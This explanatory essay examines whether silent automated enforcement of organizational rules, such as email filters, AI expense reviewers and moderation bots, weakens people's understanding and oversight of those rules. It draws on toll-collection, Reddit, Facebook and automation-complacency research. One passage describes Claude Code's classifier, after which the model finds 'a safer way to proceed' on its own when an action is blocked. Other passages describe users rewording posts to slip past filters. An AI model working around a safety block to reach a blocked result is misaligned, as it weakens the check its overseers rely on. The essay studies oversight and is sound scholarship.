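# Does invisible automated enforcement erode people's understanding of the rules?

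## Automated enforcement and what it means to understand a rule

Automated enforcement is the use of software to apply an organization's rules. For example, an email system holds back a message, an expense tool approves a receipt, or a booking form refuses a date, without an employee having to decide at that moment. This appeals to organizations because software applies a rule to every case quickly and cheaply, while human reviewers tire and disagree with one another. But people who no longer encounter a rule may come to know less about it, and then nobody is well placed to notice that the software applies it wrongly or that the rule no longer serves its purpose. Few researchers have measured this effect directly, so most of the evidence comes from related settings such as road tolls, accounting, medicine and online forums.

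### One rule, enforced four ways

A hypothetical firm sells booking software to dental clinics and forbids its staff to send customer records to addresses outside the firm. A salesperson writes an email to a freelance analyst, attaches a spreadsheet of two hundred customers, and presses send. What happens next depends on how the firm enforces its rule.

With manager review, the message waits until the sales manager opens it. The manager sees the spreadsheet and asks the salesperson what the analyst needs, and they agree to send totals without names. With a pop-up, a warning appears while the salesperson is still writing, and she can remove the file or send it anyway. With an explained block, the system returns the message to her with a sentence on why customer records may not leave the firm. With silent stripping, the system removes the spreadsheet and sends the message without notifying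 anyone. The analyst replies that the attachment seems to be missing, and the salesperson blames the email system.

Ordinary office software offers versions of all four. Microsoft's *Mail flow rule actions in Exchange Online*, from the manual for its hosted email service, lists forwarding a message to the sender's manager for approval, rejecting it with an explanation, and deleting it without notifying anyone. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* (DLP stands for data loss prevention) describes the pop-up, a warning that appears above the recipients' names while someone composes an email. Google's *Filter messages with attachments* covers stripping. An administrator can set Gmail to remove attachments from outgoing mail and add text alerting the recipients, but the page mentions no such notice for the sender.

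The salesperson is the *rule subject*, the person whose conduct the rule governs. The *rule owner* is the person or team responsible for the rule's content and able to change it, here the firm's privacy manager. A *firing* is a single instance of an automated rule blocking, correcting, flagging or approving something. Approvals are the easiest firings to overlook, because people rarely ask why they got what they wanted.

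*Invisible enforcement* is enforcement that the person affected, or the person responsible for the rule, does not notice when it happens. Calling enforcement invisible therefore requires specifying to whom, and at the firm this differs from column to column.

| | Salesperson (rule subject) | Sales manager (reviewer) | Privacy manager (rule owner) | Analyst (outsider) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager review | Notices if the manager objects | Notices | Hears of it if someone reports it | Notices nothing |
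| Pop-up | Notices | Notices nothing | Can find it in a log, if one exists | Notices nothing |
| Explained block | Notices | Notices nothing | Can find it in a log, if one exists | Notices nothing |
| Silent stripping | Notices nothing, or an unexplained glitch | Notices nothing | Can find it in a log, if one exists | Notices a missing file, without the reason |

The legal theorists Ződi and Bódig (2025) draw a related distinction in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*. They hold that a demand guides people as a norm only while disobedience remains a practicable option. Technology that makes violations impossible, such as a golf cart whose GPS control keeps it on a set path, controls behaviour in a different way. By that test, the pop-up guides the salesperson, while the explained block and silent stripping control her. Whether she can see the rule is a separate matter from whether she can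 disobey it. The explained block shows her the rule even though she cannot break it, while a system that secretly recorded her violations for a year-end review would let her break the rule without showing it to her.

Automated enforcement can hide the text of a rule, the fact that it was applied, or the reason it was applied. Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, has an AI reviewer that works from a policy document separate from the one employees see. According to Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent*, that document can hold notes visible only to administrators and the agent, and employees aren't told when it changes. Enforcement itself can also be hidden, as when a filter silently removes a file. In other cases, people can see that a rule was applied but not why. Microsoft's default warning is "Your email conflicts with a policy in your organization," whichever policy applies, and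 when a message matches several rules, the sender sees only the tip from the most restrictive one. Administrators can write a more specific warning.

A rule's failure to fire is harder to spot than any of these, because it leaves nothing to look at. If the salesperson's account lists no manager, Exchange delivers her message without the review. Gmail cannot open password-protected files, so a filter that searches attachments for customer data would miss a locked spreadsheet, and Google warns that it cannot guarantee detection in any case. A rule can also fail to fire because of the *rule set*, meaning all the rules that one system enforces together, including their order and exceptions. When an Exchange rule quarantines a message, the system skips the rules further down the list and does not check them if someone later releases the message. If the firm's customer-records rule is among those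 skipped, the records go out. In each case the salesperson sees what she would have seen if her message had broken no rule. If she is used to pop-ups, she may take their absence as permission.

### Six parts of understanding

"Understanding a rule" covers at least six things that a person can know separately. For example, a salesperson may be able to recite the rule but still misapply it, while a manager may have settled fifty cases without ever looking at the wording. Each of the six can be tested at the firm with its own question.

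- That the rule exists. Is there any restriction on where a customer list may go?
- What it requires. Which records does it cover, and which addresses count as outside?
- How it applies to a new case. May the salesperson share her screen with the analyst while the spreadsheet is open?
- What it is for. What harm could follow if the spreadsheet reached the analyst?
- Where its exceptions lie. The firm's outside auditors ask for invoices with customers' names on them. May they have them?
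- Who can change it. If the rule keeps getting in the way of legitimate work, who has the authority to rewrite it?

The ways of enforcing the rule differ in which of these six things they could teach. Microsoft's default warning shows the salesperson only that some policy exists. The explained block also shows her what the rule requires and perhaps what it is for. If she talks to her manager, he or she could explain how the rule applies to a case and describe an exception or two, but might equally say only "you can't send that." Silent stripping teaches her none of the six.

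In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) give a reason to distinguish a rule's requirements from its application and its exceptions. They argue that organizations write down the positive rule but leave the cases where it fails to memory and anecdote. One of their examples is a customer-service policy of empathizing with upset customers before discussing a solution, which doesn't cover the customer who wants a refund figure and finds the repeated sympathy aggravating. Their paper is conceptual and concerns AI systems that receive the procedure without knowledge of its exceptions, but the point applies to people as well. If only the employees who have handled the exceptions know them, a firm's written policy preserves only part of what its staff knew.

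The test of knowing who can change a rule has roots in legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules that govern conduct from rules about those rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* lists among the latter a "rule of change", which enables a society to add, remove and modify valid rules. A salesperson who knows every detail of the records rule, but not that the privacy manager can amend it, will assume that a bad rule has to stay as it is. The salesperson could also pass all six tests and still think the rule foolish, because understanding a rule is separate from agreeing with it. Hart wrote about agreement too, as part of an "internal point of view", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* describes as an attitude of endorsement and obedience among officials.

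She could also fail some of them without much harm to the firm. To do her job, she needs to know that the rule exists, what it requires and roughly how it applies. The privacy manager can't judge a proposed change without knowing the rule's purpose and exceptions. So one person can come to know less without reducing what the organization can find out.

An organization can have access to facts that none of its employees remembers. Gillin (2026), in *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*, reports on a startup whose product checks messages written by AI agents before they reach customers. It logs the original message, the rule triggered, the action taken and the resulting output. With such a log, the privacy manager could reconstruct every firing of the customer-records rule even if nobody at the firm remembered one. To do so, the manager would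 need a reason to open the log and enough knowledge to interpret it. The record is also easy to lose. In Exchange, clearing one checkbox on a rule keeps its matches out of the rule reports. And a log of firings would not include the locked spreadsheet that got through, because the rule never fired on it.

In *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, an early legal essay on rules built into technology and surroundings, Tien stresses that norms depend on common knowledge, meaning that each person knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Tien notes that victims of a privacy breach may each think theirs is an isolated case. Similarly, if ten salespeople each lose an attachment and blame the email system, they won't share a belief that a rule is at work, even though the firm has ten pieces of evidence for it.

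### The argument in premises

The worry about invisible enforcement can be stated as an argument about auditing and revising rules. Auditing means checking whether the *enforced rule*, the behaviour the software actually imposes, matches the *written rule*, the policy people can read. Revising means changing a rule when it no longer serves its purpose.

1. Invisible enforcement removes encounters with the rule.
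2. Encounters build and maintain knowledge of the rule.
3. Manuals, training and logs do not make up for the loss.

Therefore people's understanding of the rule declines.

4. Auditing and revising a rule need that understanding, or signals that only encounters produce.

Therefore auditing and revision both suffer.

Tien made much of this argument, with governments in mind, in the 2003–2004 volume of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. The essay's central example is a neighbourhood where drug dealers use coin payphones because nobody can trace the calls to their homes. When the phones are removed, neither the dealers nor anyone else can make untraceable calls there. A visitor looking for a phone is inconvenienced but sees no sign that anybody made a decision, so nobody complains that it was unwise, and the constraint persists. In ordinary enforcement, people detect a breach, report it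 and choose whether to pursue it, often in public. Tien calls this a "social feedback mechanism", because a rule that looks unjust in use may provoke an outcry and then be amended or repealed. The payphone example is hypothetical and the essay is mainly about constitutional norms such as privacy, so it describes a mechanism that could operate inside a firm but gives no evidence of how often it does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a related argument, contending that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

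Premise 1 is nearly true by definition for anyone who can't see the enforcement. Its weak point is the comparison with the situation before automation. If nobody at the firm enforced the records rule before the filter was installed, the filter didn't remove any encounters with the rule. People also still encounter the rule in some situations, such as when a new colleague asks about it or a clinic raises it while negotiating a contract.

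Whether encounters with a rule build knowledge of it, as premise 2 claims, must depend partly on the quality of those encounters. *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews*, published by Ramp, describes an employee who submits a flight with a seat upgrade. One reviewer approves it, assuming policy allows upgrades, another rejects it, and a third approves it to clear the queue. Ramp sells automated review and so has an incentive to make manual review look bad, but the scene is believable, and an employee who met the rule through those three reviewers would learn little about it or learn it wrong. The premise also conflates skill erosion, in which a person loses through disuse what she once knew, with failure to learn, in which a newcomer never acquires the knowledge.

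Premise 3 is a matter of degree. Annual training could plausibly keep employees aware of the rule and its wording while doing little to help them apply it to screen-sharing or the auditors' invoices. A firm that relies on silent stripping also has one less reason to teach the rule. Tien points out that a rule backed by sanctions generally deters only people who know about it, whereas a constraint built into the surroundings may work better when nobody perceives it as deliberate. Tien's example is that most parents know the way to stop a small child playing with a noisy toy is to remove it secretly.

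The "or" in premise 4 matters because some of the work requires understanding, while other parts require a signal, such as a complaint, a request for an exemption or a dispute over a borderline case. Someone who has never heard of the exception for auditors, for example, cannot tell a wrongful block from a correct one. But signals can stop even when people still understand the rule. The privacy manager may know the rule thoroughly and still not hear that the filter is removing files that clinics requested and were entitled to, because everyone involved assumes it is a glitch. Even where signals exist, people may check less than the risk warrants because the system usually works, a habit known as automation complacency. The second conclusion could therefore hold even if the first were false, and showing that training keeps everyone well informed would answer only part of the argument.

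One reply accepts all the premises but sees no problem. The firm wanted its records to stay inside, and the filter keeps them there whether or not anybody understands the rule. That is a fair answer as long as the rule is right and the filter catches what it should. The disagreement is then about how often one of those conditions fails and whether anybody would notice.

### Why AI enforcement raises the stakes

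Older filters match file types, number patterns and addresses, so people still had to enforce the rules that call for judgement. AI systems that read a written policy can now take over many of those rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented freely available models that interpret a developer's own policy at the moment of use. Ramp reports that more than 1,000 finance teams handed first-pass expense review to its agent within six months of launch, and that human reviewers can concentrate on the 10–15% of transactions that require judgement. These are a vendor's figures, but they give an idea of how many encounters could disappear. But enforcement that employees cannot see may also give the rule owner a better view than before, because, according to Ramp, the agent flags outdated or unclear rules and administrators can see where violations cluster.

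The other change is that software increasingly takes the actions as well as checking them. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, describes enforcement across fleets of hundreds of AI agents through a mix of fixed rules, classifiers and language-model judgments. ZeroDrift's service can replace an agent's message with a compliant one, without involving a human if the customer wishes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a classifier has replaced permission prompts by default on most plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, when the classifier blocks an action, the model usually finds a safer way to proceed on its own or asks the user. The tool returns to manual approvals only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

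Suppose the salesperson at the booking-software firm has such an agent. She asks it to send the analyst whatever he needs. The filter blocks the spreadsheet, the agent sends totals without names, and she gets a note that the job is done. The analyst receives the same data he would have received after her conversation with the manager, but she still does not know that the firm has a rule about customer records.

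## What people learn about a rule by meeting it

If the first two premises hold, the salesperson would know more about the records rule if the filter had stopped her openly. The best evidence on whether people learn this way comes from road tolls and online forums. Drivers and forum users also have to follow rules, but an employer doesn't set them, so the findings apply only partly to a firm.

### Tolls that drivers no longer hand over

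A driver who pays a toll in cash has to count out the amount. Electronic toll collection deducts it from an account as the car drives through the plaza, so the driver never needs to know how much it is. *E-ZTAX* (Finkelstein, 2009) used the spread of these systems across the United States to study what happens when people stop noticing a charge.

In May 2007, Finkelstein surveyed 214 people at an open-air antiques show who had driven there that day on the Massachusetts Turnpike. The survey compared each driver's guess of the toll with the actual toll for the entrance and exit they had used. Among drivers who had paid electronically, 62% at first said they did not know the toll, compared with 2% of cash payers. When pressed for a guess, 85% of electronic payers got it wrong, compared with 31% of cash payers. Electronic payers' wrong guesses were too high by an average of $1.33, more than the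 average toll of about $1.15.

A 2004 telephone survey covered 362 people from New Jersey who regularly used the bridges and tunnels into New York. Among electronic payers, 38% did not know the toll or would not give a figure, compared with 20% of cash payers. Of those who did give a figure, 83% of electronic payers and 40% of cash payers were wrong. Electronic payers may have done worse partly because they had a harder question. Their toll was $5 at peak times and $4 at other times, while the cash toll was always $6.

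Frequent use of the road did not make up for the difference. The New Jersey drivers crossed regularly, yet most of those who paid electronically misstated the toll. In the Massachusetts sample, 27% of electronic payers usually paid a toll on their way to work, compared with 12% of cash payers, according to Finkelstein's online appendix. The electronic payers still knew less about the price. People can be subject to a rule every day and learn nothing about it if they never have to act on it. For premise 2, an encounter therefore counts only if it requires some attention.

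The main weakness of both surveys is that they compare different drivers. People choose whether to get a tag, and someone who doesn't care about a dollar may be both more willing to get one and less likely to remember the toll. The electronic payers in Massachusetts lived in richer areas, drove more expensive cars and more often had postgraduate degrees. Adjusting for these differences, and for age, sex and commuting, only narrowed the gap in "don't know" answers from 60 percentage points to 58, and the gap in wrong estimates from 54 to 51. But the survey didn't measure indifference to small sums, so the adjustment couldn't remove its effect. The Massachusetts drivers had paid the toll that same day, so few can have forgotten it. Most of those who didn't know it had probably never taken it in, which makes this a failure to learn rather than skill erosion.

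The rest of the study concerns the authorities that set the tolls. Finkelstein collected the toll histories of 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, covering 50 years on average. By 2005, 87 of them had introduced electronic collection, at different dates, so she could compare each facility's toll growth before and after the change while allowing for nationwide trends. Tolls in the sample rose by an average of 2% a year. Once a facility had electronic collection, its toll rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. Drivers adopted the tags slowly, and electronic payments levelled off at around 60% of the total after about fourteen years. By then, Finkelstein estimates, tolls were 20 to 40% higher than they would have been under cash collection. Most of the difference came from more frequent increases, as the yearly chance of one roughly doubled from 7.7%.

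Toll setting also became less tied to elections. State and local governments usually appoint the toll authorities and keep some influence over them. Under cash collection, toll increases were about 75% smaller in state election years than in other years, as one would expect if politicians feared annoying drivers. This difference disappeared under electronic collection. The change was statistically significant for years when only the legislature was up for election, but not for years with a governor's race.

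The election result is hard to explain without a loss of awareness, since lower running costs, for instance, give an authority no reason to stop worrying about voters. Finkelstein also considered whether drivers accepted higher tolls because paying had become less trouble. In 1985 a driver stopped to pay eleven times along the Garden State Parkway and twice on the New Jersey Turnpike, so electronic payment saved far more trouble on roads like the Parkway. But tolls did not rise faster on those roads. Tolls also did not rise significantly when bridges and tunnels began collecting in one direction only, which halved the number of payments. Construction projects did not explain the increases either.

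Voters who overestimated a toll may still object less when it goes up, probably because they do not notice the increase. NBER's *Hidden Taxes Are Easier to Raise* (2007), a summary of an early version of the study, gives this as the most plausible explanation. Traffic data are consistent with it. Under cash collection, a 10% rise in the toll cut traffic by about 0.6%, and even that small response weakened as electronic payment spread. But nobody observed drivers failing to complain, so it remains an inference that their unawareness led to higher tolls.

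Some toll authorities automatically sent drivers a monthly statement, while others sent one only on request. Finkelstein found no detectable difference between the two in how electronic collection affected tolls, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one. This is only a hint that a later record may not replace the act of paying. It bears on premise 3, that manuals, training and logs do not make up for lost encounters.

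A toll is a price, whereas the firm's rule is a prohibition. Drivers pay the full toll whether or not they know the amount, but a salesperson who doesn't know the records rule may break it where no filter operates, by reading the customer list out over the phone or handing over a printout. Her ignorance therefore does more harm. It may also be easier to cure, because tolls vary from trip to trip, while she could learn from a single explained block that customer records must stay inside the firm. The election result applies least to the firm, since drivers vote for the governments behind the toll authorities and employees rarely vote on company policy.

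### Posted rules and explained removals

Reddit, a discussion website, has many thousands of communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators who enforce them. These rules are closer to company policy than a toll is, because they forbid things and newcomers often don't know them.

The most rigorous test comes from r/science, a Reddit community that had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes a randomized trial, published in full in 2019, that ran for 29 days across 2,190 discussions of journal articles. Some of the discussions opened with a message about the rules. The moderators changed the forum's code so that they could not see which ones did, and then moderated as usual. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the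 message listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and mentioned that the forum had 1,200 moderators. A newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules without the message, and the message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. Newcomers also posted 70% more comments in discussions that had the message.

The second effect makes the first harder to interpret. Matias points out that the software could observe only people who commented, so the higher compliance could come from newcomers behaving differently or from different newcomers joining in. Suppose that 100 newcomer comments without the message become 170 with it. If the original 100 were no better than before, but the extra 70 came from careful people who follow the rules 73% of the time, overall compliance would rise by roughly the full 8 points without anyone having learned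 anything. The message would still have been useful for showing careful people that they would be welcome, but the higher compliance would not be evidence that reading a rule changes what someone does.

The trial also tested a posted rule, which newcomers read before doing anything, whereas under premise 2 they would learn the rule from having a comment removed. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, come closer to testing that. They examined 32 million Reddit posts and compared what people did after removals with and without an explanation. Explanations often described the community's norms, and people who received one had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

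This study is observational because moderators decided who got an explanation. They may have given explanations mainly to people who seemed well-meaning and who might have improved anyway. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules. So Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert show that explained removals are associated with later compliance, as premise 2 predicts, but not how much of the improvement the explanations caused.

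A much larger data set supports the finding about bots. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed Reddit users after 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. They counted users as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor kept having posts removed. Compliance was higher after a bot acted than after a named moderator or an account shared by the moderating team did. This makes it unlikely that automation by itself stops people from adjusting, but it doesn't show that bots teach better, because bots and people may handle different kinds of violation. The researchers identified moderation events from public messages explaining a removal to a particular user, so every bot in the comparison had told the user what it did, and the data exclude silent removals.

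Encountering a rule without an explanation can teach people very little. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), reports a survey of 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. According to its abstract, 37% did not understand why. Losing the post had not taught them which rule they had broken or how. They resemble the salesperson who gets Microsoft's default warning that her email conflicts with some policy. Some of the others may also have misunderstood the rule, since the survey relied on users' own reports of whether they understood.

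### Silent against visible enforcement

A direct test would enforce the same rule silently on some people and visibly on others, then measure what each group knows. For spelling, a researcher could randomly assign writers to a program that underlines "recieve" and leaves them to fix it, or to one that changes it to "receive" as they type. After a few months, the researcher would take both programs away and count the misspellings. For the records rule, half the salespeople would get silent stripping and half the explained block, and after six months everyone would answer the questions on the six parts of understanding. Autocorrection leaves the right spelling on the screen, where the writer may notice it, but silent stripping shows the sender nothing. If writers learned little from autocorrection, salespeople would probably learn even less from the filter.

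Facebook's moderation system creates a comparison of this kind, although the outcome is behaviour, not knowledge. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million comments by adult users in the United States over three months. A classifier scored each comment for how likely it was to break the policy on violence and incitement. Above one score, Facebook hid the comment from anyone using the default view, and the paper mentions no notice to the commenter. Above a higher score, Facebook deleted the comment and sent the commenter a warning. The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, which relies on a comment just below a cutoff being much like one just above it, so that which side it falls on is almost random.

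Deletion with a warning clearly reduced later violations among people with no recent ones. In the following week, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer comments per person, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the cutoff. The reduction was still there after 28 days. People also commented less at first, but this wore off within about three weeks, so they seem to have returned to the conversation and broken the rules less often. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author's later violations, despite a first-week sample of more than 700,000 people. The estimate was precise enough to make any reduction larger than about 0.01 comments per person unlikely.

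Deleting a comment with a warning changed later behaviour more than quietly hiding one of nearly equal severity. Comments just below the deletion cutoff were normally hidden, so the measured effect of deletion is the difference between the two treatments. It therefore matters less that the hiding result comes from a different cutoff, and that hiding might have done more if Facebook had applied it to worse comments.

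Besides being more visible, however, deletion is a harsher measure and removes the comment from the conversation altogether. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West found that in threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, a deletion also reduced violations by other participants, who saw no sign that a comment had ever been there and so can't have learned anything from it. Presumably they had one less provocation to answer, and the author may also have been provoked less in the first few days. But a calmer thread is a poor explanation for an effect that lasts four weeks, and the warning is a better one. It remains unclear whether the warning taught people what the policy forbids or only that Facebook was watching.

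### How often people would have met the rule

Even if people learned from every visible enforcement of a rule, making enforcement invisible could remove only the encounters they would otherwise have had. The number of such encounters ranges from many to almost none, depending on the rule. If they occur at random, at an average rate of λ per person per year, the chance that someone encounters the rule at least once in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. Over five years, the chance is 1 − e^(−5λ).

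| Average encounters per person per year | Meet the rule within one year | Meet the rule within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 39% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 10% |

If the booking-software firm has 200 salespeople and each would run into the records rule twice a year on average, about 173 of them would meet it in a given year. A silent filter takes that encounter away from all 173. If a rule catches the average person once in ten years, only about 19 would meet it in a given year. The other 181 would not have met it that year under any form of enforcement, so whatever they know about it must come from somewhere else. The worry about invisible enforcement is therefore strongest for rules that people run into often.

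Real encounters are less evenly spread than this. Suppose that half the salespeople handle customer lists and meet the rule four times a year on average, while the other half never do. The average across all staff is still two, but only 49% meet the rule within a year. Those who don't meet it generally have the least need to know it, though that may change if they move to another job.

Some encounters also teach nothing. If 37% of encounters left people baffled, as in the survey of Reddit users, the rate of useful encounters would fall from 2 a year to 1.26, and 72% of the staff would learn something instead of 86%. Brief or thoughtless encounters, like a daily trip through a toll plaza with a tag on the windscreen, would lower that share further.

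When one filter enforces many rare rules, people can still run into rules often. If a firm has a hundred rules and each person meets each rule once in ten years, that person has about ten encounters a year. Nobody would get to know more than a fraction of the rules that way, but people would be reminded regularly that the firm restricts what they send, and they might find out whom to ask about it. If the filter enforces every rule silently, people could lose that general awareness too, even though no single rule accounts for much of the loss.

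### Learning only how to avoid being caught

Enforcement may teach people how to get past the enforcer, which is not the same as understanding the rule. On r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer community, every title must end with a question mark, and software can check for one. Someone whose title is rejected can add a question mark to a statement and post it. That person has learned what the software checks for, but the moderators wanted actual questions. At the dental-software firm, a salesperson who has seen the explained block might try to get past it by renaming the columns in her spreadsheet or putting a password on the file.

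A large experiment gives this objection some support. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, randomly divided 97,616 users of 33 Reddit communities into two groups. One group saw messages about the rules while drafting a post, and in some cases could not submit until the draft complied. The other posted as before and risked removal afterwards. People with guidance submitted fewer posts, 46,522 against 53,500, but more stayed up, 24,527 against 23,268. Reddit's automatic filter removed 35% fewer contributions from this group, while human moderators removed about as many as before. Among people who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7% more from those with guidance. The researchers take this as a sign that some people had changed their wording just enough to get past the software.

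That last comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment. It leaves out everyone who read a message and gave up, so the two groups no longer match, and the people who persisted may have been more determined to begin with. The experiment as a whole is also not good evidence of learning. The guidance stayed on throughout the 28 days that the researchers followed each user, so they could not see what people would have done without it. Newcomers also gained no more from it than regulars did, though they should have if the messages had mainly been teaching unfamiliar rules.

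The same doubt affects every study that measures compliance by counting removals. On Facebook, the classifier that triggered the warnings also helped to count later violations, so a person who learned to phrase threats in a way it missed would appear to have stopped making them. Zhou and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say it is unclear whether explanations lead to real compliance or to strategic circumvention. This is less of a problem for the r/science trial, because moderators reviewed comments themselves and would probably have recognized a reworded insult.

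The objection narrows premise 2 but does not defeat it. A person who dodges a rule on purpose must know that it exists and roughly what it covers, which is more than she would have learned from silent stripping. She may still not know the rule's purpose or exceptions, and the forum studies offer little reason to think she would learn them from a removal notice. Evasion also gives organizations a legitimate reason for silence, because explaining each block shows people how to get around the filter. A firm that fears deliberate theft of its customer list may reasonably keep quiet about what triggers the filter, but it can still tell everyone that the rule exists.

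### Learning from colleagues and documents

People may also learn most of what they know about rules without breaking one. New employees read a handbook, sit through training and ask colleagues. If people learn mainly in these ways, a silent filter does little damage to their understanding of the rules.

People on Reddit do seem to learn from other people's cases. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied users of r/science and r/AskReddit who had seen an explanation of why someone else's post was removed. They went on to post and interact more than similar users who hadn't seen one. This shows that other people's cases affect those who see them, but it doesn't show that bystanders followed the rules any better. When Facebook deletes a comment without leaving a trace, the other participants have no case to learn from.

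Silent enforcement also limits what people can learn from colleagues. Take the rule that catches each person once in ten years, and suppose that everyone it catches complains to ten colleagues. Each employee then meets the rule or hears about it 1.1 times a year on average, and the share who come across it within a year rises from 10% to 67%. Talk can therefore spread knowledge of even a rare rule through most of an office. If the filter is silent, nobody has anything to complain about, and both shares fall to zero. The first table therefore understates how much knowledge is lost to silence when people talk to each other about the rules. Colleagues can make up for that loss only to the extent that they know the rule from another source, such as a manager who helped to write it or an employee who remembers the days before the filter.

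Documents do not depend on encounters in this way, and the r/science trial is the best evidence that they can work. Newcomers' comments complied more often where a three-sentence message appeared. But the message stood at the top of the discussion, in front of people about to comment. The forum already had written rules, and in the month before the trial its moderators removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments. Some of those newcomers surely knew the rules and ignored them, but for the rest, written rules had not been enough. A handbook that an employee reads in her first week is more like the forum's ordinary rules than the trial's message, because months may pass before she has a customer list to send.

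## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

Even if no salesperson notices the filter at the dental-software firm, the privacy manager can open the log and compare what was removed with the written policy. If the manager does this regularly and well, the sales staff's knowledge matters less, because one person still understands the rule and sees how it is applied. Research on pilots, plant operators and office workers gives some reason to doubt that people keep checking once a system has worked well for a while. Hardly any of this research concerns rule enforcement, so some of its findings apply here better than others.

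### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, yet they leave those operators the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Operators usually have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

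People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

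Even an attentive operator would struggle to check the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot keep up and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle what is acceptable. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer an impossible task. The privacy manager's task is easier because, given a few minutes with one email, the manager can probably tell better than a filter whether a clinic was entitled to a file. But the manager cannot read ten thousand emails a day, and the manager's advantage over the software shrinks as AI systems take over rules that call for judgement.

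Taking over also requires knowledge of the process, which Bainbridge thinks people acquire and keep only by using it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Some in the industry worried that automated plants ran well because their operators had once controlled the process by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. This leads to Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because operators so rarely need to step in. For the firm, this would mean that a filter that almost never errs requires more teaching about the records rule, even though it makes the teaching seem unnecessary.

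Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal until the fault is too large to control, which is why Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Suppose a faulty report template at the firm adds customers' names to every file. A filter that silently removes the names stops them from leaving the firm, but nobody repairs the template because nobody notices the fault until the filter misses a file.

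*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and much of it concerns emergencies. An operator may have seconds to stabilize a plant, while the privacy manager can spend a morning on one disputed email. Bainbridge grants that people can solve problems impressively when they have time, so the difficulty of taking over from automation applies only weakly to company rules. Her points about monitoring and unused knowledge apply more directly. *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

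### Complacency and bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguishes two ways people rely too much on automation. In *automation complacency*, people check the machine too little and miss malfunctions they would have noticed if they had been doing the task by hand. In *automation bias*, people follow the machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it.

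Suppose the filter sends the privacy manager a weekly list of the attachments it let through. The list has been clean for a year, so the manager closes it after the first page and misses a locked spreadsheet on the fourth. In another week, the filter blocks an invoice to the firm's outside auditors and labels it a violation. The manager opens the case, recognizes the auditors' address, and knows that the policy makes an exception for them, but upholds the block because the filter is usually right. Missing the spreadsheet is an example of complacency, and upholding the block is an example of automation bias. The manager would have caught the spreadsheet by reading the whole list. With the invoice, the manager already had the necessary information and would have done better to decide before seeing the filter's label.

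Both errors appeared in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants monitored a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to prompt them, and followed its wrong recommendations when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts are prone to both complacency and bias, and simple practice or instructions don't eliminate either.

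People can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the software missed.

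*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block for half of the group and 9 for the other half. For a second group, the software alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

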